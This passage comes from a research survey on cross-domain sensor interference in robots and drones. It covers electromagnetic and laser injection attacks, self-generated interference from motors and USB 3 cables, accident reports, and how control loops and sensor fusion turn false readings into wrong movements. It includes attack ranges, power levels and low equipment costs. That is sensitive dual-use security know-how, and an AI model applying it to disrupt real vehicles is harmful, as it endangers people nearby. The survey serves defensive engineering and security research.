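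*Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how electromagnetic interference can damage camera images in two ways. Wrong pixel values appear as scattered dots, and lost rows produce bands of false colour. The bands appear because the rows of a colour chip alternate between red-and-green and green-and-blue pixels. When a row is lost, the next one takes its place, and the processor assigns the wrong colours to its pixels. The researchers produced these effects with 1 to 5 watts from 5 to 20 centimetres away, while testing a way to detect the interference. They report that such damage has cut the performance of some vision programs by more than half.

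In *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a new type of interference that enters CMOS chips through their analogue part. The CMOS design may therefore protect less than the 2021 comparison of two chips suggested.

Radio waves seldom disturb a drone's motion sensors themselves, but they can corrupt the readings on the link to the flight controller. Jang and colleagues targeted this link in 2023. Jiang, Long and colleagues list several such studies on drones and class all the attacks as disruption, meaning that the controller receives corrupted data but the attacker doesn't choose the values. Choosing them would require knowing precisely when the receiver reads each bit. On links with a separate clock wire, which tells the receiver when to read, interference can corrupt either the data or the timing. Similar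 interference can also affect wires that carry commands to motors.

### Laser light on microphones, pressure sensors and gimbals

Sugawara and colleagues, who sent voice commands into microphones by laser, also measured how large a voltage a bare microphone produces when the laser's current varies. A laser diode gives little light below a threshold current. Above it, the brightness rises in proportion to the current, so varying the current can accurately reproduce a voice's waveform in the light.

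Laser colour made little difference in these tests, which used only blue and red light and so could not have revealed the separate infrared path that Cyr and colleagues later measured.

Pressure sensors also contain thin membranes that light can reach. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which Tanaka and Sugawara used a laser to inject signals into MEMS pressure sensors. They attribute the effect to electric charge released by the light. Many drones estimate their height from air pressure, so a false reading could make that estimate wrong. The experiment is evidence that laser light can interfere with these sensors, but it does not yet show a practical attack on a drone, because it used a fixed installation costing more than $10,000 and the survey gives no range for it.

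Xiao and colleagues suggest that light may also disturb amplifiers and converters, because these contain transistors too. An opaque case would block this light, but a microphone needs an opening for sound, which also lets light in.

Light can also affect a motion sensor without reaching it. When a strong laser pulse hits a solid surface, it heats a small spot so quickly that the surface vibrates and gives off sound. Shamsi and colleagues used this effect to blur the picture from a drone's gimbal camera. Li and colleagues list a laser attack on a drone gimbal as affecting detection, not tracking. There is no comparable evidence that a laser can steer the camera towards a chosen target.

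### Sensors that reveal sound and pictures

Some couplings let a robot's sensors collect or leak information unintentionally. In 2020, Sami, Tan and colleagues described LidarPhone, which uses the lidar of a robot vacuum cleaner as a microphone. Speech makes nearby objects vibrate very slightly, and the vibration changes the laser light they reflect. Software can recover information about the sound from these changes in the lidar's signal.

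In LidarPhone, the lidar receives its own reflected light rather than a false signal, and the sound acts only on the object that reflects the light. Xiao and colleagues therefore exclude it from their survey as a use of the sensor's intended function. The distinction makes little difference to someone in the room, because a machine without a microphone may still pick up speech.

Camera cables can emit radio waves as well as receive them, so they also leak information. The changing voltages that carry a digital picture produce faint radio signals. Long, Jiang and colleagues reconstructed high-quality video from these signals in *EM Eye*.

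### Short range or careful aim

The radio experiments worked at much shorter distances than the laser experiment on microphones:

| Study | What receives the signal | Greatest distance shown |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Electrodes of a tactile sensor | 3 m |
| Jin and colleagues | Lidar circuits | 5.5 m to hide a car, 0.5 m to switch off a lidar |
| Ren and colleagues | Analogue electronics of a CCD camera | 0.6 m, with most applications tested at 0.07 m |
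| Zhang, Yang and colleagues | Cable of a CMOS camera | 0.2 m |
| Sugawara and colleagues | Microphone diaphragm and chip | 110 m |

Jiang, Long and colleagues found that most radio attacks require physical access or close proximity, although a few have reached more than 6 metres. Researchers often assume that stronger amplifiers and better antennas would extend the range, but few have tested this. Under the inverse-square rule, an antenna that needs 50 watts to reach 5.5 metres would need 200 watts for 11 metres and 5,000 watts for 55 metres. A more directional antenna would need less power, but it would usually be larger and have to be aimed more accurately.

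Timing is another reason an attacker must get close to control a sensor's reading. A steady wave at a suitable frequency may be enough to disrupt the sensor, but to place false pressure on a chosen finger or a false shape in a picture, the attacker must match the sensor's timing. This often means picking up the sensor's faint radio emissions, which fade quickly with distance.

Cost is a weaker obstacle. Much of the bulky, expensive equipment that Xiao and colleagues describe consists of laboratory instruments for searching a wide range of frequencies. Once Jin and colleagues knew which frequencies worked, they could use equipment costing less than $200 to reproduce every effect on one lidar except the false points. A small budget therefore doesn't rule out an attack from close by, such as one using equipment hidden under a robot's work table.

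Laser beams spread little, and Xiao and colleagues note that cheap, hand-held lasers have dazzled optical sensors from more than 10 metres. But a laser needs a clear line of sight to the sensor, while radio waves can pass through a door or a plastic cover. Keeping a beam on a small sensor over a long distance usually requires a tripod. At 100 metres, an aiming error of less than a thousandth of a degree moves the beam by a millimetre, about the width of a microphone's opening. A wider beam is easier to aim, but less of its light enters the opening.

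Hitting a robot's microphone with a laser is much harder when the robot is moving. At walking pace, it travels a millimetre in less than a thousandth of a second, so the attacker would need a precise tracking system to keep the beam on the microphone. By contrast, in the moving-vehicle tests by Jin and colleagues, a person in a car pointed the radio antenna by hand.

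## Robots that disturb their own sensors

An attacker with a loudspeaker or an antenna has to get close to a robot to disturb its sensors, but the robot's own motors, cables and computers sit a few centimetres from those sensors and run whenever it does. Autopilot manuals treat interference from these parts as a routine problem when setting up a vehicle. Investigators have linked a robot's own vibration or movement to the crash of a drone and the loss of a spacecraft at Mars.

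### Motor current and the compass

A drone's magnetometer measures the magnetic field along three axes, and the autopilot works out the heading from the horizontal part. Electric currents create magnetic fields too. At a distance r from a long straight wire carrying a current I, the field is

B = μ₀I / 2πr

where μ₀ is a constant, 4π × 10⁻⁷ in standard units. A wire carrying 20 amps, an ordinary battery current for a mid-sized drone, produces 80 microtesla at 5 centimetres and 20 microtesla at 20 centimetres. The Earth's field is between about 25 and 65 microtesla. In Britain it is about 50, but it points steeply into the ground, so only about 20 microtesla of it is horizontal. A false field of 20 microtesla at right angles to that part would turn the compass reading by 45 degrees.

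The current also has to return to the battery. The return wire carries it in the opposite direction, so its field opposes that of the first wire. If the wires lie side by side, the compass is almost equally far from both, and the two fields nearly cancel. For wires a small distance d apart, what remains is about

B = μ₀Id / 2πr²

If the wires take separate routes, they enclose a loop. ArduPilot's *Magnetic Interference*, a guide to one of the main open-source autopilots, uses the field on the axis of a circular loop of radius R, at a distance z from its centre:

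B = μ₀IR² / 2(z² + R²)^(3/2)

Far from the loop, this falls with the cube of the distance. The formulas give these values for 20 amps:

| Wiring | Field at 5 cm | Field at 20 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Single wire | 80 microtesla | 20 microtesla |
| Two wires 5 mm apart | 8 microtesla | 0.5 microtesla |
| Loop of 5 cm radius | 89 microtesla | 4 microtesla |

*Compass Power Compensation*, from PX4, another open-source autopilot, uses a rule in which the field falls with the square of the distance. That rule is correct for a pair of wires and ArduPilot's cube rule is correct for a loop, but real drones contain both. According to ArduPilot's guide, a board feeding four separate speed controllers, the circuits that drive the motors, forms four loops. The wires from the controllers to the motors matter less because their current alternates.

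Before flying, a builder normally calibrates the compass by turning the drone in all directions. This corrects for steel screws and other magnetic parts, whose field is constant relative to the drone. It can't correct for the field of the motor current, which is absent while the motors are off and changes with the throttle in flight.

ArduPilot's *Advanced Compass Setup* warns that a wrong heading can make a vehicle circle or fly away, because the autopilot pushes it in the wrong direction when steering towards its target. This can happen within seconds, as it did in a 2019 accident in Gloucestershire, although the disturbance there came from outside the drone. According to the UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch's report, *Aerialtronics Altura Zenith ATX8*, the drone took off from a bridge over a railway and drifted away in a flight that lasted 13 seconds. Its compass heading was correct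 again by about 10 metres above the ground, just as the drone accelerated and began to descend. The operator later found places on the bridge where a hand-held compass was wrong by up to 140 degrees.

The ATSB, Australia's transport safety investigator, says that fly-aways "are not rare". Its use of the term includes those that follow a lost radio link, so it is unclear how many begin with a compass error, let alone one caused by the drone's own wiring.

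### What a flight log shows

Turning a magnetometer changes how much of the Earth's field each axis measures, but not the total strength, √(x² + y² + z²). The total should hardly change over a short flight in open country. If it rises and falls with the throttle, the power wiring is adding its own field. *GPS Placement*, a guide by the drone electronics maker ARK Electronics, calls this a clear sign that the compass is too close to the motor wires or battery leads.

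However, interference can cause a serious heading error while barely changing the total field strength. Suppose the Earth's field is 50 microtesla, 20 of it horizontal, and a cable adds 10 microtesla horizontally, at right angles to the Earth's horizontal component. The total rises only to 51, but the heading shifts by 27 degrees. Comparing the reading on each axis with the battery current is a better test.

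In a crash discussed on ArduPilot's forum under the title *Compass Variance for Unknown Reason on Here3*, a six-motor drone went out of control soon after take-off. Other users saw in its log that the magnetic field at the first compass changed sharply with the throttle, while the second compass seemed unaffected. But the owner said that the drone had already made 10 to 12 flights with the same wiring. According to a later post, the compass had been too close to the rest of the equipment, and putting it on a tall stand solved the problem. This supports interference from the drone's own equipment as the cause, although it doesn't explain why the earlier flights went well.

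### Measuring the motor's field and subtracting it

With the wiring fixed in place, the false field is proportional to the current. ArduPilot's motor calibration, CompassMot, relies on this. The builder holds the drone still and raises the throttle while the software records the compass and the current. It then calculates a factor k for each axis and corrects the readings in flight:

B_corrected = B_measured − kI

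If one axis changes by 12 microtesla as the current rises from 0 to 30 amps, k is 0.4 microtesla per amp. At 20 amps, the software subtracts 8 microtesla.

QGroundControl, a program for setting up drones, recommends CompassMot for vehicles that have only an internal compass and suffer significant interference. It adds that the method works well only with a battery current monitor. Without one, the software has to use the throttle instead. A forum user, diyohl, explains that the correction factor is then the change at full throttle rather than the change per amp. This version is less accurate because current isn't proportional to throttle. PX4's guide shows a log in which a correction based on current fitted well, while one based on thrust was unusable.

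PX4 has a similar procedure. The builder straps the drone down with its propellers on, so that the motors draw as much current as in flight, then slowly raises the throttle to maximum and lowers it again. A program then fits the correction to the recorded data. According to the guide, the result becomes invalid if the cables can move.

A correction based on total current can also fail when a drone turns or tilts, because some motors then draw more current and others less. The total may stay the same while the magnetic field at the compass changes, because the current is divided differently among the wires.

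Crewed aircraft have a related problem. *Airborne Magnetic Anomaly Navigation with Neural-Network-Augmented Online Calibration* (2026) describes the Tolles-Lawson method, the standard correction for magnetometers on survey aircraft. The method compensates for the aircraft's metal parts, but not for equipment being switched on or off or passengers moving their devices.

Software can separate a wanted signal from a steady disturbance if the signal alternates at a known frequency. The drone in *Validation of two-wire power line UAV localization* (2022) estimated its position from the magnetic field of a power line, which alternates 50 times a second. The researchers extracted that field by fitting a sine wave, but still had to move the magnetometers away from the motor supply cables to reduce noise. Software can't use frequency to separate the Earth's field from the field of a steady battery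 current in a compass reading, because both look constant.

A second sensor can sometimes supply the correction. *A Precise Real-Time Force-Aware Grasping System for Robust Aerial Manipulation* (2026) describes a flying robot whose touch sensors infer force from a magnetic field. When the robot tilted, the Earth's field changed their readings although nothing was pressing on them. The researchers fixed a reference magnetometer to the body and calculated

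B̂ᵢ = Bᵢ − (Sᵢ/S_ref) R B_ref

where Bᵢ is the reading of touch sensor i, B_ref is the reference reading, R converts between the directions in which the two sensors point, and Sᵢ/S_ref allows for their different sensitivities. With no load, the corrected readings stayed near their baseline as the robot tilted. This works because the Earth's field is the same at both sensors. The field of a nearby cable would differ between them, so the subtraction would leave an error.

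### USB 3 cables and satellite navigation

Many robots carry cameras that send their pictures through a USB 3 cable. It carries 5 billion bits a second, so each bit lasts T = 0.2 billionths of a second. The USB 3 standard requires devices to scramble the data, which makes the bits look random. A random stream of bits has no single frequency. Its power spreads over a wide band in proportion to

(sin(πfT) / πfT)²

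which is greatest near zero frequency and first reaches zero at 1/T, or 5 gigahertz (GHz, billions of cycles per second). GPS satellites transmit at about 1.18, 1.23 and 1.58 GHz. At these frequencies, the formula gives 83%, 82% and 71% of the maximum. Cables and connectors that leak some of this power therefore produce noise in all three GPS bands at once, and a filter that removed it would also remove the satellite signal. The older USB 2 standard is about ten times slower and, according to ARK's guide, affects GPS only weakly.

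Intel's *USB 3.0 Radio Frequency Interference Impact on 2.4 GHz Wireless Devices* (2012) reports measurements of this noise. In a chamber that absorbed outside radio waves, Intel's engineers held a probe close to an external hard drive. Connecting the drive raised the background noise by nearly 20 decibels, or nearly a hundredfold in power. In a separate test, a laptop's USB 3 socket raised the noise by about 25 decibels, or roughly 300-fold.

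In another test, a wireless mouse whose receiver was in the socket next to the hard drive's worked at 2 feet (0.6 metres) but lagged at 3 feet. When the receiver was plugged in directly above a USB 3 flash drive, the mouse didn't respond even at 1 foot. The hard drive had the same effect whether the computer was writing to it or was only connected to it, so pausing a camera's recording may not help a robot's receiver.

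Intel measured at about 2.4 GHz, the band for Wi-Fi and wireless mice, rather than in the GPS bands. The formula gives 44% of the maximum at 2.4 GHz, so the signal on the cable should be somewhat stronger at the GPS frequencies. How much of it escapes depends on the cable and its shielding. The probe was very close to the source, and an antenna farther away would pick up less. But satellite signals reach the ground weaker than a receiver's own electronic noise, so a much smaller increase in noise could still matter.

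Several manufacturers report that USB 3 can disturb satellite receivers. Inertial Sense's *Interference Considerations*, a manual for navigation sensors, says that customers have had GPS interference from USB 3 and fixed it with shielding and filters. The typical symptoms are a weak signal and a long wait for a position. The camera maker Teledyne Vision Solutions acknowledges in *How can I minimize interference between my USB 3.1 camera* that USB 3 devices and cables can disturb GPS units. ARK's guide says that the noise can rise by 20 decibels or more and stop reception completely, but it cites Intel's paper and gives no measurement of its own. The claim that USB 3 can disturb GPS is therefore well supported, but the figure of 20 decibels for the GPS bands is not.

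ARK Electronics' *USB Peripherals* advises builders to measure the noise in the GPS bands on their own robot before a test flight, with the camera running, then shield the cable if necessary and measure again.

### Vibration from motors and moving parts

Sound has little effect on a motion sensor unless its frequency is near the sensor's resonance, but a motor can shake the whole sensor through the frame. A slightly unbalanced propeller turning at 12,000 rpm shakes the frame at 200 Hz. The peak acceleration is (2πf)²x, where f is the frequency and x is the frame's maximum displacement from rest. At 200 Hz, a displacement of just 0.02 mm produces about 3 g. According to Inertial Sense's manual, the company's sensors may become less accurate above that level.

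The accelerometer correctly measures the robot's own shaking, which averages out to zero, but aliasing or clipping can turn it into a slow or steady false reading. An autopilot adds up acceleration over time to get speed, and speed to get distance. A constant error of 0.1 metres per second squared in vertical acceleration therefore causes errors of 1 metre per second in speed and 5 metres in height after ten seconds, unless another sensor corrects it.

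A sensor's accuracy also depends on where it is mounted. Developers told Xiao and colleagues that MEMS vibration sensors gave inaccurate readings at certain places on a computer's main board, where the assembled system resonated. A sensor that passes tests on its own may therefore fail once it is installed in a robot.

Vibration was the probable cause of a serious incident at a drone show in Durham on 29 March 2025. The AAIB's *Uvify IFO* (2025) reports that one of 540 drones left the formation and climbed to 196 metres, above the limit set in its software. Its motors then cut out automatically, and it fell into a hedge 50 metres outside the area the operator had kept clear of people. Nobody was hurt.

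The operator, the software developers and the manufacturer agreed that vertical vibration had led to wrong estimates of the drone's position and height. The software calculated that the drone was descending and increased thrust to compensate. The vibration "possibly" came from a worn motor. The operator decided to inspect the motors on all its drones and to enlarge the cleared area until a software fix was ready.

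The report doesn't explain how vibration upset the position estimate, and it also mentions satellite positioning errors. It is a correspondence report. The AAIB (2025) bases such reports wholly or largely on information from the pilot and can't assure their accuracy. But three parties with access to the drone or its software reached the same explanation, so this is much stronger evidence than a forum diagnosis.

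A single jolt can do as much harm as continuous vibration. NASA's Mars Polar Lander disappeared on 3 December 1999 as it was about to land. Each of its three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground, so the computer could switch off the engines. According to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, tests on similar hardware showed that these sensors gave a false signal when the legs unfolded, which would have happened while the lander was still hanging from its parachute. The software treated the signal as a landing if it lasted two consecutive readings. Spaceflight Now attributes the signal to the shock of the legs snapping open.

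The *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), by a review board of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, found "little doubt" that the engines had shut down too early because the software treated any leg movement as contact with the ground. The lander sent no data during its descent, so the board couldn't exclude other causes. This is a borderline case of cross-domain coupling because the leg sensors probably registered a real movement, and the error lay in how the software interpreted it.

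Engineers had known about the false signals. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2001) says that neither the software requirements nor the test plans required checking that the lander could withstand them. The engineers also didn't repeat the full test of the legs after correcting a wiring fault. A team reviewing the mission before the landing had listed a false touchdown signal as a possible failure but, according to the JPL report, had no concerns after the manufacturer described the software and its testing.

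Vibration also distorts images. Most digital cameras have a *rolling shutter*, which records the rows of an image one after another. If the camera shakes during the recording, each row shows the scene from a slightly different angle, and straight edges become wavy. If the last row starts 20 milliseconds after the first, a 200 Hz vibration leaves four waves in the image. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a rotation of a tenth of a degree each way shifts the edges by nearly 2 pixels each way. A shorter exposure reduces blur but not this distortion, because the rows still start at different times. The waves can add false motion to estimates of the robot's movement that software makes from the images.

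### Airflow and sunlight on a barometer

Many drones estimate their height from air pressure, which is about 101,000 pascals near the ground and falls by only about 12 pascals per metre. A pressure error of one part in 8,000 therefore shifts the height estimate by about a metre.

Moving air can easily cause such an error. Air that comes to rest against a surface raises the pressure there by

q = ½ρv²

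where ρ is the density of air, about 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre, and v is its speed. At 10 metres per second, q is about 60 pascals, equivalent to 5 metres of height. The barometer registers only part of this, depending on its case and the direction of the air. Flow straight into an opening raises the pressure, while flow across it can lower it. The error therefore changes with the drone's speed and propeller thrust. Close to the ground, air from the propellers can also build up under the drone. The extra pressure makes the calculated height too low, and the autopilot may respond by climbing.

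Sunlight may release electric charge in a pressure sensor's chip, as laser light appears to have done in the experiment on such sensors. Xiao and colleagues list barometers among the sensors made vulnerable by their exposed membranes. But we can't infer from the laser experiment how large the error is in daylight, because daylight is much less concentrated than a laser beam.

Sunlight also warms the electronics. According to Inertial Sense's manual, direct sun or wind can change the temperature fast enough to make motion sensors and position estimates less accurate, even though the system corrects for ordinary temperature changes. A drone's sensors can move in and out of the sun as it turns, so the error may depend on which way the drone is facing.

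### A robot's noise in its own microphones

A robot that takes spoken commands has to pick out a voice from the noise of its own motors and fans. Suppose a motor 10 centimetres from the microphone is as loud at its source as a person speaking 3 metres away. The voice travels 30 times as far, so its sound pressure at the microphone is 30 times lower, or about 30 decibels. An ordinary filter can't remove the motor noise without also removing speech at the same frequencies. A robot vacuum cleaner can stop its motors to listen, but a drone needs its motors to stay in the air.

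Some of the noise reaches the microphone through solid parts instead of the air. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which vibrations passed through a solid material into a microphone's diaphragm. Vibrations from a motor can take a similar path when the motor and microphone share a frame, so foam over the microphone's opening may remove less of the noise than a builder expects.

### Turning a robot's parts against its sensors

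Xiao and colleagues suggest that an attacker could exploit such couplings by making a compromised device disturb its sensors with its own components. They call this a "self-attack" and have in mind targets such as fast drones, which are hard to hit with sound or radio waves from outside.

Researchers have used microphones to show parts of how a device can disturb its own sensors. In 2023, Xia, Chen and Xu used a device's own speaker to send commands to its microphone. In 2021, another team made capacitors, which are common electronic components, give off ultrasound that could carry voice commands. Trippel and colleagues had earlier used a music file to disturb a phone's own accelerometer, a motion sensor.

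The idea that an attacker could use the sound of a robot's own motors to disturb its motion sensors is still conjecture. Xiao and colleagues leave the question of how to make motors produce such sound to future research. According to ARK's guide, speed controllers switch the motor current on and off 10,000 to 100,000 times a second, a range that includes the resonant frequencies of many gyroscopes. But drones routinely fly with such controllers, which suggests that normal switching seldom disturbs the gyroscope badly. An attacker would have to make the motors much louder at the gyroscope's resonant frequency while they continued to drive the robot.

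It is also unclear why an attacker who can command a drone's motors would need to deceive a sensor, since they could simply switch the motors off. A self-attack makes more sense for someone with less access, such as the developer of an app that is allowed to play sounds but not to steer.

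## How false readings and interference become wrong movements

A false sensor reading does harm only if it changes how the robot moves, and often it doesn't. Zhang, Luo and colleagues, in *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, reviewed 121 papers on cars, ground robots and drones. They stress that an attack can succeed against one component and still leave the vehicle on course.

Most robots use their sensors in more complicated ways than a lamp that switches on in the dark, which responds directly to its light sensor. They correct each movement using the next reading, combine readings from several sensors into one estimate, and often use a neural network to interpret pictures or sound. Xiao and colleagues argue that each of these features absorbs some disturbances and makes others worse.

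### What feedback corrects and what it copies

Suppose a controller tries to hold a joint angle or a rate of rotation at a target r. The actual value is y, the sensor adds a false amount n, and an outside push d, such as a gust of wind, acts on the machine. The controller responds to the difference between target and reading with a strength L, called the gain:

y = L(r − (y + n)) + d

Solving for y gives

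y = (L/(1 + L))(r − n) + d/(1 + L)

A feedback loop with a gain of 99 reduces the effect of a push to 1%, but it also turns 99% of a false sensor reading into real movement in the opposite direction. Feedback therefore corrects errors in the motors but turns errors in its own sensor into movement. This is how a gimbal turns a camera to counter a rotation that never happened, and how radio interference makes a robot hand crush a cup.

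The gain falls as a disturbance gets faster, because motors take time to respond and heavy parts resist shaking. A force that reverses 50 times a second moves a free mass only a hundredth as far as an equal force that reverses 5 times a second. In a simple loop with a cut-off frequency f_c, the share of a false reading that becomes movement is

1/√(1 + (f/f_c)²)

and the share of a push that the controller fails to correct is f/f_c times as large. For a cut-off of 5 Hz:

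| Frequency of the disturbance | Share of a false reading that becomes movement | Share of a push that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 Hz | 100% | 1% |
| 0.5 Hz | 99.5% | 10% |
| 5 Hz | 71% | 71% |
| 50 Hz | 10% | 99.5% |

At 50 Hz the controller hardly corrects a push at all, but the machine's own inertia has already made the effect small.

### Why real drones crash above 5 Hz

Xiao and colleagues write that flight controllers are immune to most false gyroscope oscillations above about 5 Hz. The figure comes from Jeong and colleagues, who measured it in a simulation with perfect timing.

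Researchers ran the PX4 autopilot on a computer with a simulated drone and added false oscillations to the drone's sensor readings. Even with the software's digital filter switched off, the drone crashed only when the oscillation was slower than 5 Hz. With the filter on, a false rotation reading that oscillated at 100 Hz and peaked at 230 degrees per second in each direction made the drone vibrate only slightly.

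When the same software ran on a real flight-control board connected to the simulator, the drone crashed in every case. The cause was *sampling jitter*, small variations in the time between readings. The software should have taken a reading every 4 milliseconds, but the interval varied with a standard deviation of 457 microseconds on the board and 103 microseconds in a commercial drone.

A timing error of 100 microseconds makes no difference to the measurement of a real tilt, which changes much more slowly. But a 5,000 Hz vibration completes a cycle in 200 microseconds, so the same error can move a reading from a peak to a trough. With such errors, aliasing produces noise at all frequencies up to half the sampling rate instead of a single slow wave. The slowest part of this noise passes through both the filter and the control loop.

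Jeong and colleagues then added jitter to the pure simulation. For accelerometers, 6 microseconds was enough to cause a crash, while gyroscopes needed more than 80. This is probably because a gyroscope's electronics shift the vibration to a lower frequency before the software reads it, so the same timing error covers a smaller part of a cycle.

A real drone hovering at 2 metres also stayed in the air when the false readings had exact timing and crashed when the drone's normal jitter affected that timing. The researchers inserted these readings through the drone's software, so the test isolates the effect of timing but doesn't show that a loudspeaker could produce readings as strong. The weakest gyroscope oscillation that crashed both of their simulated drone models had a peak of about 115 degrees per second. Of the six gyroscope models they exposed to sound, only one produced a higher peak,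 at 144 degrees per second, although two others exceeded 100.

Jitter may also help explain why Son and colleagues could so reliably bring down a drone with sound, even though few tones would produce an alias below 5 Hz. The 5 Hz limit applies to the control loop under ideal conditions and is not a safety margin for a real drone.

### How a small constant error builds up

A constant false reading does harm even when the timing is perfect. For example, a wheeled robot that steers by its gyroscope alone is trying to drive straight, but the gyroscope reads 2 degrees per second when the robot isn't turning. The controller turns the robot at 2 degrees per second the other way, which brings the reading to zero. After 10 seconds the robot has turned 20 degrees, but its computed heading hasn't changed.

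Its distance from the intended line is

y = (v/ω)(1 − cos ωt)

where v is the speed and ω the false rotation in radians per second, here about 0.035. This gives 28.6 × 0.060, or about 1.7 metres. After 20 seconds the robot is 6.7 metres off line.

This error grows roughly with the square of time, although Xiao and colleagues describe such errors as growing exponentially. Exponential growth requires a machine that is unstable by itself, such as a balancing robot that has begun to fall.

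A drone drifts faster, because tilting makes it accelerate sideways. If the tilt error grows by 2 degrees per second, it reaches 10 degrees after 5 seconds. By then, ignoring air resistance, the drone is moving sideways at about 4 metres per second and has drifted 7 metres.

A second sensor usually limits the error. Suppose a compass corrects the wheeled robot's heading at a rate of k times the remaining error. The error stops growing at ω/k, where the correction equals the false rotation. With k at 0.5 per second, the error settles at 4 degrees, and after 10 seconds the robot is about 0.6 metres off line instead of 1.7. A higher k would reduce the gyroscope's influence but let through more of the compass's errors.

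### How fusion can follow one wrong sensor

Many robots set this balance with a *Kalman filter*, a standard method of sensor fusion that recalculates the weights as readings arrive. The filter predicts the robot's next position or angle and keeps a variance P for the prediction, which is the square of its typical error. When a sensor supplies a measurement z with a stated variance R, the filter calculates

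K = P/(P + R)

new estimate = prediction + K(z − prediction)

The weight K, called the Kalman gain, is near 0 when the prediction is much more certain than the measurement, and near 1 when the measurement is much more certain.

If a car's lidar and IMU predict its position to within 0.1 metres, and its satellite receiver has a stated uncertainty of 1 metre, the Kalman gain K is 0.01/(0.01 + 1), or about 0.01. A satellite position that is wrong by 1 metre then moves the estimate by only about 1 centimetre. On a road with few landmarks for the lidar, the uncertainty of the prediction might grow to 2 metres. K is then 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, and the same false position moves the estimate by 80 centimetres.

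The calculation weights each sensor by its stated uncertainty, not its true error. Interference that makes a sensor noisy may be detectable, but a sensor that gives a steady, plausible false reading keeps the weight it had before.

Fusion works well when the other sensors are accurate and have enough weight in the combined estimate. Disturbing several sensors at once is difficult, partly because different IMU models usually resonate at different frequencies. But fusion can fail when one sensor dominates. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Nashimoto and others of filters that estimate a vehicle's tilt from a gyroscope, an accelerometer and a magnetometer. False signals in a dominant sensor could make the combined estimate wrong.

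The sensor that dominates can depend on how long an error lasts. In a typical tilt filter, the gyroscope determines fast changes and the accelerometer corrects slow ones, so a brief false tilt enters mainly through the gyroscope and a lasting one mainly through the accelerometer.

In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) studied a production-grade positioning system for self-driving cars that combines satellite navigation, lidar and an IMU. They used false satellite signals, which is not cross-domain coupling because the receiver is built to pick up that kind of signal. But the filter that combines the sensor data would process a false position the same way whatever caused it.

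The attack could take over the estimate when the lidar and IMU were both uncertain. Such a shift can sustain itself because correct lidar positions then lie far from the estimate, and a filter that discards outliers may discard them.

In tests on six recordings of real drives, the attack succeeded at least 97% of the time when the aim was to push the car off the road, and at least 91.3% of the time when the aim was to send it into the wrong lane. An attacker would first have to find suitable settings, but with settings that took at most half a day to find, Shen and colleagues still reached an average success rate of over 80% for both aims. These results were calculated from recorded sensor data, and no car left the road. Shen, Won and colleagues (2021) explain in *Demo* that a self-driving car needs to know its position on the map to within centimetres, and that a position error alone can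 steer it off the road.

The dominant sensor can also change with the car's movement. *The Ghost Navigator*, a study of three sensor-fusion designs, found that satellite positions receive more weight at higher speeds, but it excluded those cases because faking satellite signals for a fast-moving car is harder.

Smaller robots often have fewer backup sensors. Zhang, Luo and colleagues note that ground robots and drones usually track their local movement with wheel encoders and IMUs, sometimes along with a camera or lidar. A cheap robot with only one source of heading always has a dominant sensor.

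### Random noise and optimised disturbance

Neural networks tolerate much random damage to their input, as the lidar object detectors did with small simulated distance errors. A successfully injected signal may also fail a later check. Xiao and colleagues note that a recorded command played into a microphone by ultrasound does not easily pass a test of who is speaking.

A simplified network shows why an optimised disturbance is more dangerous than random interference. Suppose the network adds up 10,000 pixel values, half with a weight of +1 and half with −1, and reports an object if the total is high enough. If interference changes each pixel by one unit in a random direction, most of the changes cancel, and the total typically moves by √10,000 = 100 units. An optimised disturbance also changes each pixel by one unit, but gives each change the same sign as the pixel's weight, so the total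 moves by 10,000 units, 100 times as far.

A loudspeaker or antenna can't set each pixel separately, so an attacker can adjust only a few properties of an image, such as the direction and strength of a blur, unless a printed patch supplies the finer detail.

The software that processes the network's output can also absorb or enlarge an error. A tracker may ignore an object that appears in only one frame, but if a false object appears in most frames, the tracker can fill in the missing ones. Zhang, Luo and colleagues analyse an attack that adds a false vehicle to a lidar's data. Placing the vehicle within 5 metres of the car would trigger braking directly, but this is difficult with modern lidars. A false vehicle further away could be enough if it persists and seems to move, because the prediction software may expect it to enter the car's path, making the planner brake hard. They derive this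 sequence by tracing errors through the software, and it works only if the false lidar data outweigh the camera data.

According to *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026), errors also grow because perception software rarely communicates its uncertainty to the planning and control software. The robot may then continue at full speed when it should slow down or look again. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that physical motion can enlarge an error before any correction arrives. For instance, a robot moving at 2 metres per second with a 0.2-second delay covers 40 centimetres before it starts to respond. Both papers are surveys, so they are stronger evidence for the mechanism than for how often it causes harm.

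### Interference with motor commands

Interference can also reach a motor's command wire, even when the sensors and software have worked correctly. Many small servo motors and drone speed controllers receive commands by *pulse-width modulation* (PWM), in which the length of a repeated electrical pulse encodes the command. In a common servo format, a 1-millisecond pulse sends the servo to one end of its range and a 2-millisecond pulse sends it to the other. If the range is 90 degrees, an error of 0.1 milliseconds puts the servo 9 degrees away from its intended position.

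The servo's circuit measures how long the signal voltage stays above a threshold, and the length of this pulse specifies the motor's angle. Interference on the wire can make the signal cross the threshold too early or too late, which changes the measured length. The servo's own feedback loop does not correct this error, because the interference has changed the target r in the feedback equation. The loop drives the motor to the wrong angle and resists any load that would push it back.

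*Electromagnetic Induction Attacks Against Embedded Systems* (Selvaraj, Dayanıklı and colleagues, 2018) describes attacks that disturbed sensor inputs, digital messages and a servo's command signal. This early attack on the servo could turn it in only one direction. In later experiments, interference blocked the commands to every PWM-controlled actuator tested and let attackers set the position of some manufacturers' servos. *ConFIDe*, a paper on detecting intrusions in drones, reports that altered PWM signals have caused unauthorised manoeuvres and crashes.

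Command wires are harder to disturb than the faint signal between a transducer and its amplifier. In a master's thesis, Ware (2017) found that low-power interference could affect digital logic and sensors that work at several volts, but this required more power than attacks on millivolt sensors, and possibly better antennas. Jiang, Long and colleagues add that metal enclosures and good grounding generally reduce how much interference gets in, and that research on these attacks often overlooks such practical conditions.

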